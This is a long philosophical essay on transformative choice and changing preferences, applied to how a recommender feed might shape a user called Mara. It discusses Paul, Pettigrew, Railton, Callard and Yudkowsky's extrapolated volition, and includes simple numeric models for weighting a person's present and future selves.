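Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes a man blind from birth who is considering an operation to restore his sight. Somebody could tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but he still would not know what green looks like. After the operation, he will probably find his way around less well, at least for a time, and his relationships with his family may change. If he knew what seeing was like, he could understand why it was worth these drawbacks, but as it is he can only take someone's word for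 it.

Paul also points out that the testimony comes from people whom the experience has already changed. If everyone who had undergone a frontal lobotomy seemed content, nobody would think that a good reason to have one. In another of her examples, vampires may all be delighted to be vampires, but the person deciding whether to become one is not a vampire and may not care what vampires enjoy. If the experience produces the approval, it is not an independent check on whether the choice was right.

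The objection about approval is a separate one, and it seems stronger to us. It would stand even if Pettigrew had dealt with missing knowledge completely, because it does not depend on anyone's inability to imagine the future. It also casts doubt on later endorsement, which is a person's approval, in hindsight, of what they were shown or how they changed. If Mara says next year that she is glad her feed filled with climbing, it may have shown her something that already suited her, or it may have made her into someone who likes what it showed her.

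Pettigrew has a good answer to the charge of inauthenticity. He would consult the survey to learn about himself, not to follow the majority. If he learned that the respondents' tastes differed drastically from his in every other area, he would disregard the 70% figure, whereas someone deferring to them would have no reason to. Dougherty and colleagues add that a decision can be "first-personal" because people imagine an experience from the inside or because they aim to satisfy their own desires. Authenticity plausibly requires people to aim at their own desires, and they can use evidence from any source to do that.

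According to Villiger, Paul thinks a person can authentically refuse heroin without imagining what it is like, because science shows so clearly that it causes long-term harm. This exception seems to help her critics. If good enough evidence can replace imagination for heroin, somewhat weaker evidence presumably could partly replace it for climbing.

Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become. If Mara wants to find out what being a climber is like, she has a reason to start whether or not she would enjoy it. Villiger reports that this proposal won little support, partly because it does not help someone choose between two new lives. If Mara is also thinking of joining a band, she would discover something whichever she chose. The philosopher Agnes Callard, a critic of the proposal, thinks people can instead work towards values they do not yet fully grasp.

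### Does novelty matter?

Dougherty and colleagues go further than Pettigrew and argue that the newness of an experience does "no special work" in making these decisions hard. They reject the third step of the argument because not knowing what an experience is like is different from not knowing how good it is. They imagine a free fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people an experience that almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside but has excellent reason to go in. Similarly, most people don't know what extreme torture is like but can still rationally avoid it.

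Besides relying on testimony, people can watch how others behave. Nobody needs to know what it is like to be a dog to see that one racing about on a beach is happy. People can also reason from similar experiences. For example, someone who dislikes anchovies and soy sauce will probably dislike Vegemite.

If the third step were sound, it would also make decision theory useless for nearly every decision, because nearly every decision has some chance of leading to something new. A first date, for example, has some small chance of leading to parenthood, so a person deciding whether to go would have to put a value on parenthood.

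Dougherty and colleagues agree that the decision to have a child is hard, but they attribute the difficulty to problems that also arise in choices about familiar things. Prospective parents do not know whether they will experience postnatal depression, pride, or both. Their friends give conflicting reports. The freedom to pursue one's own projects and the joy of watching a child grow may be too different to compare precisely. Parents' preferences may also change, and standard decision theory does not specify how much weight the new ones should get.

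Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This undermines the idea that new experiences are especially hard to forecast, but the earlier disputes over forecasts of feelings suggest that people may not predict either kind very well.

Other evidence fits Paul's view of imagination. Healthy people who imagine having a serious condition, such as paraplegia or kidney failure, consistently predict lower wellbeing than people with the condition report. This is a reason to distrust what healthy people imagine, and it seems to be a reason to ask patients instead, as Pettigrew would. Paul could reply that the patients may have changed what they care about, as the vampires did. We think her critics have the stronger argument about missing knowledge, but they have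 not solved the problem of changing preferences, and Dougherty and colleagues don't claim to have.

### From one choice to thousands of videos

The argument about missing knowledge mostly does not apply to choosing what to watch in a feed. Mara has watched thousands of short videos, so she knows what it is like to watch another. A climbing video does not teach her what climbing is like. Paul makes a similar point about films when she suggests telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you saw it on screen. Missing knowledge becomes a problem only if the videos lead Mara to consider something like climbing every Saturday for a year.

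The argument about changing preferences applies more widely, because a preference shift (a change in what a person wants that a recommender system has helped to cause) does not require any new kind of experience. But Paul and Pettigrew write about people who know they are facing a decision. If a feed changes people, it does so through thousands of small exposures, and nobody chooses any of them in order to become someone else.

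Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Opting*, from the mid-1980s, offers better terms for this. She holds that decision theory suits medium-sized decisions, such as planning the week's groceries, an example from *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021). In small decisions, a person has no reason to prefer one option, as when taking a sweet from a bowl of identical ones. In a big decision, which she calls opting, the person knows that the choice is likely to transform their core beliefs and desires and that they cannot go back. The option they turned down also stays with them, and they may judge how their life has gone against it. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne to marry.

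People who drift, by contrast, know that they are making decisions but don't realize that any of them is big. They take one small step after another, and no one can see until later that these steps together determined the course of their lives. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people becoming locked into a career or a marriage without ever having definitely decided on it.

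Mara's case is close to drifting, but if Brown is right that pausing on a video barely counts as a decision, she decides even less than a drifter does. Unlike Edward VIII, who knew what he had given up, she also has no rejected option to look back on, because she never sees the videos the feed left out or learns what they might have led her to care about.

A simple model shows how the steps could add up. Suppose a Saturday with friends is worth 60 to Mara and a Saturday on the climbing wall is worth 40. She enjoys each evening of climbing videos, and each one lowers the value of the Saturday with friends by 0.1 and raises the value of the climbing Saturday by the same amount. After 100 evenings the two are equal, and after 200 the climbing Saturday is worth 60 and the Saturday with friends 40. If somebody had offered Mara this exchange on the first evening, she might well have refused, or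 at least asked for time to think. But each evening she compares the videos only with what else she might do that night, and the change in her values is too small to notice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether each small step towards a transformation could be rational even if a single leap could not. If Mara counts only the evening's enjoyment, every step is rational. But if she knows that the evenings add up, she has to count their combined effect too. Then, on the first evening, she faces the same problem as the man deciding whether to adopt, which is whether to judge the result by the values she has now or by the ones she will have. Dividing the change into 200 steps makes her less likely to think about this problem, but does not solve it.

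Small steps can nevertheless be a sensible way to approach a big decision, and Ullmann-Margalit recommends them where they are available. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before emigrating. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* calls this strategy testing the waters. Mara would be testing the waters if she booked one lesson at a climbing wall to find out whether she liked climbing. She would have a clear question, and she could stop after the lesson. Watching climbing videos for two hundred evenings gives her no such occasion to take stock. She could unfollow every climber in a few minutes, but by then she would no longer want to.

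It might count in a feed's favour that it changes people slowly. Villiger describes a debate about whether patients can give informed consent to therapy with psychedelic drugs, which may change their values quickly. Psychotherapy can also change people's values, but it works slowly, which may be why fewer people doubt that patients can consent to it. Someone who is changing slowly has time to notice and object. But psychotherapy patients have usually asked for help in changing, and they talk about how it is going. People who open an app for something to watch have done neither, so the extra time protects them only if they happen to notice the change.

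None of this makes drifting wrong in itself. Ullmann-Margalit accepts that every choice changes people a little, and many good marriages began with a coffee that neither person thought important. The model also depends on the small shifts accumulating. Mara's friends and her job influence her too, and a dinner on Friday might undo a week of climbing videos. If that usually happens, her feed may hardly change what she cares about.

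If the shifts do accumulate, the platform is better placed than Mara to see it. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit observes that marrying is rare in any one person's life but common across a society, so institutions can encourage people to decide one way or the other. Similarly, Mara drifts only once, while the platform can see what many users who started with the same faint interest were watching a year later. If it also asked them whether they were glad of the change, it could tell Mara their answers while she still preferred her Saturdays with friends. She would then have roughly the evidence that Pettigrew recommends and a decision to use it in, though all of it would come from people whom the videos might already have changed.

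## Is there a settled answer to who a person would want to be?

Mara's reflective preference, meaning what she would want after enough thought, may already be settled, like the answer to a long multiplication that nobody has worked out yet. Or it may still be undecided, like the ending of a half-written novel. A feed that tried to serve this preference would have a different job in each case. Reports from people who once shared her faint interest in climbing would help her most if the preference were already settled.

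### What a better-informed Mara would want

One way to defend the first view is to define a person's good as what they would desire under better conditions. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how philosophers reached this definition by repairing a simpler theory, that something is good for people if they desire it. Someone may desire a strong drug only because they don't know its long-term effects, so philosophers required that the person be informed. People can have information without understanding it, so philosophers also required understanding. Even a full description of two films doesn't tell people how each would affect them, so philosophers added experience of the alternatives. Finally, they added sound reasoning about means. The resulting theories are called full-information accounts.

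Richard Brandt gave an influential account of this kind in 1979. He held that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. A wish that Mara formed because of a colleague's sneer might fail this test.

But a fully informed person has different needs. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It is good for this person to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of them would already know the times and have no desire to look them up. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose informed self has come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's desire to do hard mathematics is weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

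In 1986 Peter Railton dealt with this by treating the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. If Mara+ is Mara in that condition, then:

x is good for Mara if and only if Mara+ would want Mara to want x.

Mara+ might love hard routes in the Alps and still advise Mara to start with a beginners' lesson or keep her Saturdays free for her friends.

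On this theory, Mara can be wrong about her own good, but neither her parents nor a platform sets the standard. The theory also gives a feed a clear task, which is to estimate what Mara+ would advise. Clicks, surveys and the experience of similar people would all be evidence about the same hidden fact, and more data should make the estimate more accurate.

### A version written for machines

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a similar idea as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is to get box B. A system would find this by modelling how Fred makes decisions, correcting his belief about the boxes in the model, and predicting what he would then choose. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this to everyone. It is what humanity would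 want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that our wishes agreed.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that Railton was defining a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky was proposing a way to find out about it. Unlike a definition, which has to give the right answer in every case, a method only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. So a feed based on Railton's theory might be usable even if an objection refutes the theory.

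Yudkowsky's proposal was for a far more capable system than a recommender. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost immediately because it confused how to start such a system with what kind of world the system should produce. But his terms for what can go wrong with an extrapolation apply to feeds too. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. In the case of box B, the distance is short because he would accept the box as soon as somebody opened it, but at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

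Yudkowsky thought people should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they do it badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a superintelligence, but it seems right for a platform, which knows Mara mainly through pauses and taps and earns money from what she watches. Cases that need only a little extrapolation are common. Someone who taps on a video titled as an interview wants the interview, and would readily agree that they did not ask for the ten minutes of advertising inside. It takes much more extrapolation to replace Mara's gossip with essays over her objections because a model predicts that she would agree after three years of reading.

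### Can one adviser compare every life?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued against the idea that an adviser like Mara+ could exist. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain, he starts from the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can bias how a person experiences another. Ten years of climbing might make a quiet decade with friends seem dull to Mara+. If she had the quiet decade first, climbing might seem reckless.

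Sobel considers an adviser with amnesia, who would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be so unlike living it that she still could not judge it properly. The process might also drive her mad, and an adviser who could stay sane through it might no longer resemble Mara. Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. She argued that the adviser would have to hold conflicting points of view at once to compare the lives, and Shemmer agrees that this is impossible.

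In a comment on the LessWrong essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky argued that the person who has lived a life is not necessarily its best judge. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want that opinion to count as a reason to give it to him. He would prefer a model that accurately represented how each life would feel and evaluated it by his current values. This removes the need for amnesia, and it fits the earlier point that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. But it makes present values decisive, so anyone who thinks Mara the climber would have learned something about climbing's worth will object that it overrules the person better placed to judge.

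The order of experiences also matters. One version of Mara+ joins a climbing club first and later hears the case for every other life from friends she made there. Another starts with a reading group and tries climbing last. Both could have the same facts and still give different advice, and the standard of "full information" provides no basis for deciding which of them to believe. Their differences might fade as they learn more, but nobody has shown that they would.

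Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system would simulate many versions of Mara, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version would need to live every life, so none would need amnesia. They admit that members might misjudge lives they had not lived, and that if most paths led to madness, most of the randomly selected voters would be mad.

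A parliament also needs rules. Suppose nine versions of Mara rank three ways of spending her Saturdays:

| Number of versions | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Climbing | Friends | Reading |
| 3 | Reading | Friends | Climbing |
| 2 | Friends | Reading | Climbing |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the answer is climbing. If the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated and its votes go to those voters' second choices, reading beats climbing five to four. If the options are compared in pairs, friends beat climbing five to four and reading six to three. All three rules are reasonable, and even a perfect simulation of the nine would only predict their votes, not show which rule to use.

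Trading could give more influence to versions that care more, but the outcome depends on the terms of the bargain. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, includes a 2023 example. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that if each party to a negotiation among all of humanity started with a random chance of becoming dictator, a small minority who wanted to hurt everyone else could extort enormous concessions. Yudkowsky agreed this was reason enough to reject that starting point.

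Full-information accounts still have defenders. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on informed preferences from those based on ideal ones, and argues that the informed kind is more plausible than its critics claim. A standard that requires less information would suit a feed better. Mara can learn that she sleeps badly after watching until two in the morning without having lived every possible life. But the less information the standard requires, the less likely it is to settle whether she should become a climber.

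Where several answers are acceptable, better prediction cannot determine which one to choose, but it can help identify what they have in common. In an example from Arbital, everyone's extrapolated wishes agree that an AI should not destroy humanity but differ about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings to the people eating the pizza. Similarly, nearly every version of Mara would probably object to advertisements disguised as climbing lessons, so a feed could remove them without deciding how she should spend her Saturdays.

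### Does the adviser speak for her?

Even if there were a single Mara+, Mara might not see why she should listen to her. According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If Mara were told that her informed self wants her to climb, she could reply that someone with all that knowledge and experience is no longer really her.

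Shemmer notes that Rosati was unsure how strong this argument was. The adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense if she can answer the concerns that made Mara want advice. If Mara worries that climbing would make her lose her friends, she has reason to listen to an adviser who knows whether it would, however strange that adviser is in other ways.

A very superior adviser could also be too harsh. Sobel suggests that the adviser might see Mara's limited life as people might see their own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Mara would be better off dead. Yudkowsky attributes this to the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's own position. An adviser who ranked the experiences open to Mara would not count Mara's ordinary life as a loss. This seems a good reply, though it requires designing how the adviser judges as well as giving her facts.

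Shemmer makes the related objection that Railton's account does not specify how the adviser should get from her own desires to what she wants for the actual person. If she wants leisure for herself and hard work for Mara, she may be perverse. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the account circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the account is supposed to define what is good for someone. Shemmer also imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The convert would like the actual person to convert too, but that person has no good reason to.

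Shemmer therefore requires that the adviser be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual person reasonably trusts. He concludes that the most coherent version of the theory still falls short of the ordinary idea of wellbeing, but the requirement is a useful check on a feed. The feed's operator could not justify filling Mara's evenings with climbing by promising that she will be thankful later, even if that prediction were accurate.

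### Making the answer

People may also settle who they want to be by what they do. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) discusses Michael Bratman's account of choosing among several equally good pursuits, in which committing to one can settle what a person ought to do afterwards. If climbing and reading would suit Mara equally well, joining a climbing club might give her a reason to climb on Saturdays that she did not have before. A simulation run before she joined might have predicted that she would join, but it could not have found that reason.

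Mara can't make just anything good for herself by deciding who to become. Brown accepts that people partly create themselves, but he thinks it would be strange to try to become someone suited to pursuits one naturally avoids. If heights terrify Mara and always will, she needs to discover that. He also finds it inauthentic to make a new decision every week about who to become.

Callard argues that commitments based on existing values cannot explain how people acquire new ones. She adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, that person is only working out who they already were. If it has no rational connection to those values, it may be new, but acquiring it is not the person's own doing, so in neither case does the person create a new self.

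*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes two kinds of change using examples from Callard's own life. She gave up vegetarianism because refusing her Hungarian relatives' food conflicted with being a good guest. She already valued hospitality, so she knew in advance what she would gain. Callard calls this self-cultivation. When she entered a doctoral programme in classics at Berkeley, she saw something good in a classicist's life but could not have said exactly what it was. She translated thousands of pages, learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and gradually began to see the value of what she was doing. Callard calls this aspiration, the effort to acquire a value that one does not yet fully grasp.

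Callard escapes the dilemma by letting the aspirant's later self, rather than her present values, set the standard. The aspirant looks up to that later person and tries to understand her. The values she is trying to acquire don't cause her present efforts, but they determine what counts as success. Unlike Mara+, who could give complete advice on the first day, the aspirant's later self does not exist yet, and the aspirant comes to understand her only by working to acquire her values.

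The aspirant still needs a reason to begin. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, a term she explains in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). For example, the value of music can't fully explain why a student takes a music appreciation class, because she doesn't yet see much value in it. She may want a good grade, but if she wanted only that, she would be just as happy with an easier way to get it. Her reason has one side that appeals to her now, such as the grade, and another that she will fully see only when she has come to love music. She knows that the first side isn't the real point, so she works to stay awake at symphonies, a detail from *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine.

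The book review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that this replaces a partial grasp of one reason with two separate reasons. The student has only the first reason, but the second is the aspirational one. The objection is strong against a student who feels nothing for music and works only out of respect for it. It is weaker against Callard's account of Berkeley, where she could already see something good and wanted to see more. Mara may be in the same position if she watches a climber work out the next hold and senses that the problem is worth caring about.

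A bigger limitation is that Callard, in the essay on liberal education, assumes the changes she discusses are for the better. Her theory explains how people can rationally work towards a new value, but not how they can tell beforehand whether it is worth the effort. A recruit to a cult might struggle to stay awake through lectures for much the same reason. Aspirations can also go unfulfilled. Callard calls her own career as a classicist "brief and doomed", so a system that identified her as a future classicist in her first year would have been wrong despite having excellent evidence.

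She allows that parents, teachers and lovers help people acquire values, but says they "assist, rather than substitute for" the person's own activity. A feed could assist in the same way. If Mara searches for videos on reading a route before her first lesson, she is using the feed to learn to see what climbers see. If over two hundred evenings she drifts into caring about climbing, without thinking she has any reason to, the change has happened to her, though her viewing record might look much the same in both cases.

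### Values as policies of attention

Edelman suggests telling such cases apart by asking what people look for before they choose. When he says something witty to colleagues, he has already decided to look for witty things to say. He calls this an attentional policy, and he thinks it shows more about a person than the final choice does. It also takes attention away from other things, so someone looking for a joke has less left for being tactful.

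Edelman identifies values with the policies that people adopt through what he calls constitutive judgments. For example, someone who decides to be more honest with friends may come to think that honesty is part of what a good friendship is. Watching the road while driving is also a policy, but drivers adopt it for an instrumental reason, to avoid crashing, so it is not a value.

Edelman suggests three ways to recognise these policies in an interview. First, people give varied reasons for the policy, rather than pointing to one outcome such as keeping a job, and feel that they have only begun to discover its benefits. Second, they would not want a clone to carry out the policy for them, even if they got the same results. Third, they focus on the activity and not on whether it is bringing results. Edelman says these signs almost always appear together, but gives no figures.

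He would then give more weight to choices that express values. In his example, Janet takes a miserable job so that her children can eat, and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer would ask what else she considered. If she looked at many ways of taking responsibility, the choice may express that value. If she was desperate for any job that paid, it mostly reflects her hard situation. Similarly, Mara may pick gossip clips because work has left her too tired for anything else, in which case watching them is weak evidence that she values gossip.

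The first of Edelman's signs also fits Callard's aspirant, who senses a value she cannot yet explain. An interview might therefore reveal something in Mara's interest in climbing that a questionnaire about her goals would not. But the interview might also create what it seems to reveal, since asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. A policy such as constantly looking for evidence that one's opponents are stupid could pass all three tests and still be bad.

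Edelman admits that his method requires people to be more introspective and articulate than recording their choices does, and that its results are much harder to verify. He does not claim that such interviews could supply enough data for a recommender system. He hopes that automated interviews might eventually make it possible to infer values from other data, but inferring them that way would bring back the problem of telling apart people whose behaviour looks the same.

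### Predicting too early

If Mara is still making up her mind, an early forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. As an invented example, suppose 100 people share her faint interest in climbing. If their feeds stay mixed, 20 will take it up within a year. If the platform labels all 100 as future climbers and fills their feeds with climbing, 50 will. The label's accuracy would then rise from 20% to 50% without the platform having learned anything new about anyone.

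Neither the improved accuracy nor the approval of the 30 additional climbers would show whether the platform had helped them find a preference they already had or helped create a new one.

The forecast could also interfere with how Mara decides who she wants to be. Without it, she might have tried one climbing lesson, disliked it, gone back because a friend did, and slowly worked out what she cared about. A feed that treats her as a climber from the first week gives her fewer chances to ask whether she wants to be one. It may also crowd out the band or the novel she would otherwise have compared with climbing.

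In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. Similarly, an uncertain forecast that Mara will love climbing is a better reason to keep some climbing in her feed than to fill the feed with it.

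## Which self should decide when preferences change?

Even if the platform knew that a feed full of climbing would make Mara love climbing within a year, it would still have to decide whether to give her that feed, because her present and future selves would disagree about it.

More information may not bring a person's earlier and later selves into agreement. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out in *Preference Change* that what people want sometimes changes fundamentally, and not just because they have learned something.

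To compare the possible answers, suppose Mara now values her present feed at 6 and a climbing-heavy feed at 4. If she keeps her present feed, she will still value it at 6 next year. If she gets the climbing feed, how much she later values it depends on whether climbing becomes a lasting interest.

| What happens | Value to Mara now | Value to Mara next year |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her present feed | 6 | 6 |
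| She gets the climbing feed and climbing takes hold | 4 | 9 |
| She gets the climbing feed and climbing does not take hold | 4 | 1 |

### Letting one self decide

If present Mara decides, she keeps her feed. She has a good claim to decide, since she exists and the climber may never exist. But present selves can choose badly for the later selves who have to live with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now and probably won't at ninety, but if only his present values count, he should pay.

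Erik could reply that he wants the rides only for as long as he enjoys them. Many wants, but not all, are conditional in this way. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped this debate, recalled that as a young man he wanted most of all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Mara may want to be a reader in the same unconditional way. Parfit also objected that theories that base reasons on desires cannot explain why our future reasons should matter to us now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons sometimes have authority over a present decision.

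The philosopher Krister Bykvist gives the later self a larger role. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) suggests this might happen because the person will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage after the wedding. Whatever they choose, they will wish they had chosen differently, so regret cannot guide the choice. Bykvist argues that only people's feelings about a life while they are living it matter. The person should therefore compare how they would feel about marriage while married with how they would feel about single life while single. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, broadly accepts this solution.

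If climbing takes hold, Bykvist's idea favours the climbing feed for Mara's next year, by 9 to 6. It sensibly ignores what Mara the climber would think of the feed she gave up. But if only next year counts, Mara's present reluctance makes no difference, and a feed of slot-machine videos that could raise her later value to 9 would be just as good. Pettigrew rejects a related view, that people should give their future selves what those selves will most value, because it makes abandoning their current values too easy.

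A feed could instead serve whichever self opens the app, which is roughly what ranking by engagement does. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, shows how this can go wrong. At one o'clock he would most like to spend five minutes on social media. His second choice is to stay off it, and his last is to spend thirty minutes there. Five minutes after logging on, he most wants to stay for the full thirty minutes. By 1:31 he has logged off and gone back to his original ranking. If each self gets its way, he spends thirty minutes there, the outcome he ranks last both before and afterwards.

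In that case the selves before and after agree, so it is fairly easy to say that the system should overrule the one in between. But if Mara becomes a climber, she won't change back soon afterwards, so her later self may not agree with her earlier one.

Letting Mara's ideal preference decide means asking which preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew argues that these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. Once Mara loves climbing, she will probably also like being someone who loves climbing. He also asks why a mismatch should always count against the lower-order preference. Someone who watches gossip and wishes she didn't could end the conflict by dropping the wish.

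### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's own solution compares a person to a company whose members are that person's selves at different times. The present self is the chief executive until the next self takes over. The present self should use its own beliefs, because every self wants to get the facts right and it can already take account of what the others knew. But the other selves would have a complaint if it used only its own values, so it should take a weighted average of all the selves' values and choose the option with the highest expected value.

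Pettigrew argues for an average on the grounds that a compromise should not be needlessly far from the members' views. Suppose three friends value an evening at the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and an evening of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A group value of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be needlessly far from their views, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three. He proves that, on a standard measure of distance, any compromise other than a weighted average has this defect. The proof does not determine which weights to use.

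In Mara's case, let *w* be the weight on next year's self, so that her present self has the remaining 1 − *w*. Her present feed is worth 6 to both selves, so its average is 6 whatever the weight. If climbing is certain to take hold, then

value of the climbing feed = (1 − *w*) × 4 + *w* × 9 = 4 + 5*w*

This is more than 6 when *w* is above 0.4. So if her two selves count equally and success is certain, she should switch.

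Uncertainty makes the case for switching much weaker. Let *p* be the chance that climbing takes hold. With *w* at 0.5,

value of the climbing feed = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × [9*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)] = 2.5 + 4*p*

Now the climbing feed is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.875. Even if present Mara were given no weight, *p* would have to be above 0.625. In the earlier example, a feed full of climbing turned 50 out of 100 users with a faint interest into climbers. With *p* at 0.5, Mara should keep her present feed whatever weight she gives her later self.

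These results depend on several simplifications. The calculations include one later self and no past ones, and the later self has the same weight whether or not climbing takes hold. They also leave out mixed feeds and assume that Mara must keep the climbing feed for the whole year. If she could return to her old feed after one bad month and value it at 6 again, her average for the failed year would be about 5.6 instead of 1. With *w* at 0.5 and everything else the same, the chance of success would then need to be only about 0.71. An easy way back therefore makes it more reasonable to try the climbing feed.

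Pettigrew admits that his rule can also give different answers depending on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. In his example, he is considering adopting a child called Sophie, and at every stage he values adopting her at 2 and not adopting her at 1. But as he learns about her temperament, he will change his mind about how much he wants an introvert or an extrovert. If the calculation treats adopting an introvert and adopting an extrovert as separate outcomes and weights his selves equally, the value of adopting falls to 0 and the advice reverses. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. A platform could hardly do this for Mara, since "climbing takes hold" may cover differences that matter only to a climber.

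### Putting two selves on one scale

The sums also assume that Mara's 9 next year means the same as a 9 today. This is harder to justify than it looks, because measuring utilities by gambles doesn't fix the zero point or the size of the unit. Pettigrew compares the problem to finding the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other.

Suppose we add 3 to every value that the climbing Mara assigns. She would still make the same choices, so nothing in her behaviour could show that the new numbers were wrong. But her value for the climbing feed would rise from 9 to 12, and the weight needed for a switch would drop from 0.4 to 0.25. If we subtracted 3 instead, her value for the climbing feed would fall to 6, and no weight would be enough for a switch.

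A simple way to fix the scale is to give each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. A platform that asked Mara to rate her feed from 1 to 10 every year would do something similar. Pettigrew objects that imagination can distort these numbers. If a man keeps thinking up more horrifying outcomes, each one becomes his new zero, and the value of his lemon ice cream rises although he likes it no more than before. Similarly, a year of watching superb climbing films might raise Mara's idea of a perfect feed, so that she gives a 7 to a feed she enjoys as much as the one she gave a 9 last year.

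The economist John Harsanyi suggested that a person could rank several people's situations by imagining being each of them. Mara could try this with her later self, but Paul's argument about transformative experience gives her reason to doubt she would get it right.

Another idea is to look for things that both selves value equally. Pettigrew considers Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She expects police work to make her value conformity more. Police training will not affect her taste for chocolate ice cream, but her present and future selves would still value the outcome "I eat chocolate ice cream" differently, because it includes the rest of the life in which she eats it.

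Pettigrew settles on comparing differences in value. Suppose present Mara would give the climbing feed a 4 and a perfect evening's viewing a 9. If next year's Mara judged that the feed's value to her had risen by as much as the difference between those two scores, then it must have risen from 4 to 9. A second comparison of this kind would fix the rest of the scale.

He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgments, but they are hard to make. Next year's Mara would have to remember how much she used to care about things, and the students in Molouki and colleagues' study remembered less change than had taken place. Present Mara would also need the answer before deciding, when nobody can yet ask the climber. So the 0.4 is best read as an illustration of the reasoning, and a platform that calculated such a threshold to two decimal places would be claiming precision it didn't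 have.

### How much should the later self count?

Pettigrew finds almost no purely rational rules for setting the weights, and offers considerations that people can use instead. He takes the main one from Parfit, who argued that what often matters is how closely memories, beliefs and values connect an earlier and a later self, not whether the two are strictly the same person.

Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist, so he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he arranges that only his wife can cancel the document and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he asks. Normally someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it, but Parfit thinks the wife should refuse because, in an important sense, her middle-aged husband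 is not the man to whom she made the promise.

Pettigrew names three connections that can justify giving more weight to a past or future self. People may owe something to a past self who made sacrifices for them. They share memories and beliefs with selves close to them in time, and they may share values with a later self.

Whether past preferences should count is controversial. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent years practising to join a band, then lost interest two weeks before receiving an offer. He thinks she may reasonably give those years some weight, much as a student may consider the wishes of her late grandmother, who gave up her own interests to teach her. A recommender trained on ten years of Mara's clicks also gives her past selves some influence,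 but only because her past behaviour helps to predict her present behaviour.

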